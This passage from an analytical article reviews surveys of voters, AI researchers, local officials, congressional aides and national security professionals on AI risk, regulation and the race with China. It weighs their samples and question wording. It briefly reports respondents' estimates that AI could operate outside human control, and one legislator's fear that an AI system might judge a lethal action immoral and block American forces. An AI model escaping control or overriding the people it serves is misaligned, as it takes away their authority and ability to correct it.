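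Voters were more likely than experts to want AI progress slowed or paused indefinitely, while experts were more likely to want it maintained or accelerated. This supports Daniel Colson's claim of a disconnect between the public and the people building AI, although the experts were conference authors who may not work for the leading companies. The question did not mention China, so the answers don't show whether either group would change its view to avoid falling behind.

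More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organizations to manage most of the risk. That option also included non-governmental organizations, which may have broadened its appeal. In May 2026, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

The expert sample is the study's main weakness. The researchers emailed 8,000 people and offered $50 for about ten minutes' work, but only 118 finished the survey, a response rate of 1.5%. People with strong views about AI risk, in either direction, may have been the most willing to reply. Weighting also reduced the effective size of the voter sample from 396 to about 140, which implies a margin of error of around 8 points.

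### Elected officials and congressional staff

Local officials are the elected group with the best survey data. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,028 responses from random samples of county, municipal and township officials, about half from 2022 and half from 2023.

Of these officials, 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely by 2050, and 24% didn't know. More of them expected increased surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), while 48% expected fewer local jobs. The survey doesn't show how many feared that America would lose its lead. An official could expect AI to make war more likely because both countries were racing.

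The main finding closest to extinction risk is that the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Over the same period, support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two survey waves, and the second wave began shortly before or around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Either event could have influenced the officials, but they might just as easily have been thinking of misinformation and jobs.

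Local officials don't negotiate with Beijing, and just over half of those surveyed said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. A more relevant survey is the one of 2,060 federal policymakers that Penta Group, a consultancy, ran from February to April 2026 and described in *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Asked to pick the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation, 51% included AI, more than any other area, and 10% included business relations with China.

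The five-to-one ratio of policymakers who chose AI to those who chose trade with China doesn't measure how much they care about each issue. Someone who wanted to beat China by building AI faster, or who thought the existing export controls were strict enough, would have no reason to ask for more regulation of trade with China. Those who chose AI may have been worried about children's chatbots or fraud rather than extinction.

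It is also unclear how many of the 2,060 respondents make policy. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) calls them all policymakers and senior staff, but Penta's own description also includes "key opinion formers". Penta doesn't give a response rate.

Surveys of congressional staff have looked at narrower questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules rather than a single federal mandate. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. TechNet had found that 75% of voters favored a single national policy. The aides may disagree with voters less than these figures suggest, because the word "reasonable" made the combination easy to support.

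The average congressional aide is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, people under 30 were less than half as likely as those aged 65 and over to call American leadership in AI very important. If aides resemble other people their age, they may care less about whether the US leads in AI than the older politicians they work for do, but their jobs could make them quite unlike others their age.

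Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) asked senior Capitol Hill staff which bills Congress was likely to pass in 2026. Among them, 23% thought limits on semiconductor exports were likely to pass (30% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats), and 25% thought the same of a federal law overriding state AI rules. These are forecasts, so a staff member who wanted to keep chips from China could still have answered "unlikely". The samples are also small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 85 staff members, or about 40 from each party.

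### National security professionals in 2026

The survey closest to the subject is *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), for which Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners and experts who had worked on national security between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of the same name, 47% had experience in the Defense Department and 17% in Congress.

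When asked about threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%, and 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. The public's ranking was similar in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, where misuse also came ahead of AI acting on its own.

An adversary could be China or a terrorist group, and China could misuse AI without being ahead. Gradually ceding agency is also very different from extinction. The 72% and 39% therefore show that these professionals fear hostile people more than a slow loss of human influence, but not that they would accept a higher risk of extinction to beat China.

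A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report concern that adversaries' AI could erode America's technological superiority. Someone worried about both might want the United States to stay ahead of China and also agree with it on limits, as many members of the public do.

The respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The institute's web summary instead gives 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen, which appears to be a misreading of the median probability.

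Their estimates for a catastrophe, which the survey defined as an event that kills at least 10 million people, were much lower. One in four respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing such an event by 2050, and 40% gave it at least a 5% chance. Many of them must think that people could lose control of an AI system without mass deaths. They may be picturing a program that spreads through computer networks and does expensive but limited damage.

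In The Argument's 2026 poll, 27% of American voters said human extinction from AI was likely, which would be far worse than 10 million deaths. This suggests that security professionals, like the machine-learning experts of 2023, think the worst outcomes are less probable than many voters do. But people may use "likely" loosely and answer more carefully when asked for a percentage.

Although the professionals gave lower estimates of the danger, 61% of those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept put the risk at or above their limit. That figure includes people whose two numbers were equal, so it doesn't show that most thought the risk was already too high. According to the report's foreword, respondents leaned toward caution when balancing speed and safety. 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

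These 111 respondents aren't representative of national security officials in general. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they had thought about the subject far more than most of their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which partnered on the project and supported it, backed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but the survey deserves the same scrutiny as an advocacy poll.

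The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so respondents may have been less worried than they would be now.

### Speeches and open letters

Leaders' public statements are easier to find than surveys and give a more dramatic picture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. His statement ranks the risks directly and matches the White House's position, but it is one official's view.

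Members of Congress also use the race to argue for policies they may want anyway. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators in both parties invoke competition with China to support very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, pointed to China's new coal-fired power plants as a reason America might lose. Politicians who often mention China may be deeply worried about it, or may have found that doing so helps them win support for other goals, such as passing an energy bill.

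Politicians voice fears about AI itself too. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a House roundtable in April where discussion turned to existential concerns. Some worries were more immediate, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that losing control of AI might weaken the military, because a system could judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it.

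Open letters have a different weakness, which is that nobody knows how many people declined to sign. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the 2026 letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but the share of employees who agree with it is unknown.

### Whether officials know what the public wants

Officials could depart from public opinion because they disagree with it or because they misjudge it. The survey results above can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what officials believe voters want.

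Fewer than a quarter of the congressional staff who gave forecasts expected Congress to limit semiconductor exports in 2026, although all three chip export bills in the AI Policy Institute's June poll had majority support. The staff may have underestimated how popular such limits would be. They may equally have known the limits were popular but expected Congress to give more weight to Nvidia's objections or to run out of time.

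A direct test would be to ask members of Congress to guess what share of their voters would choose caution over a lead in AI, then compare the guesses with a poll of those voters. The members would need to see the exact poll question, because the correct guess would be 80% with Gallup's wording and 35% with Politico's.
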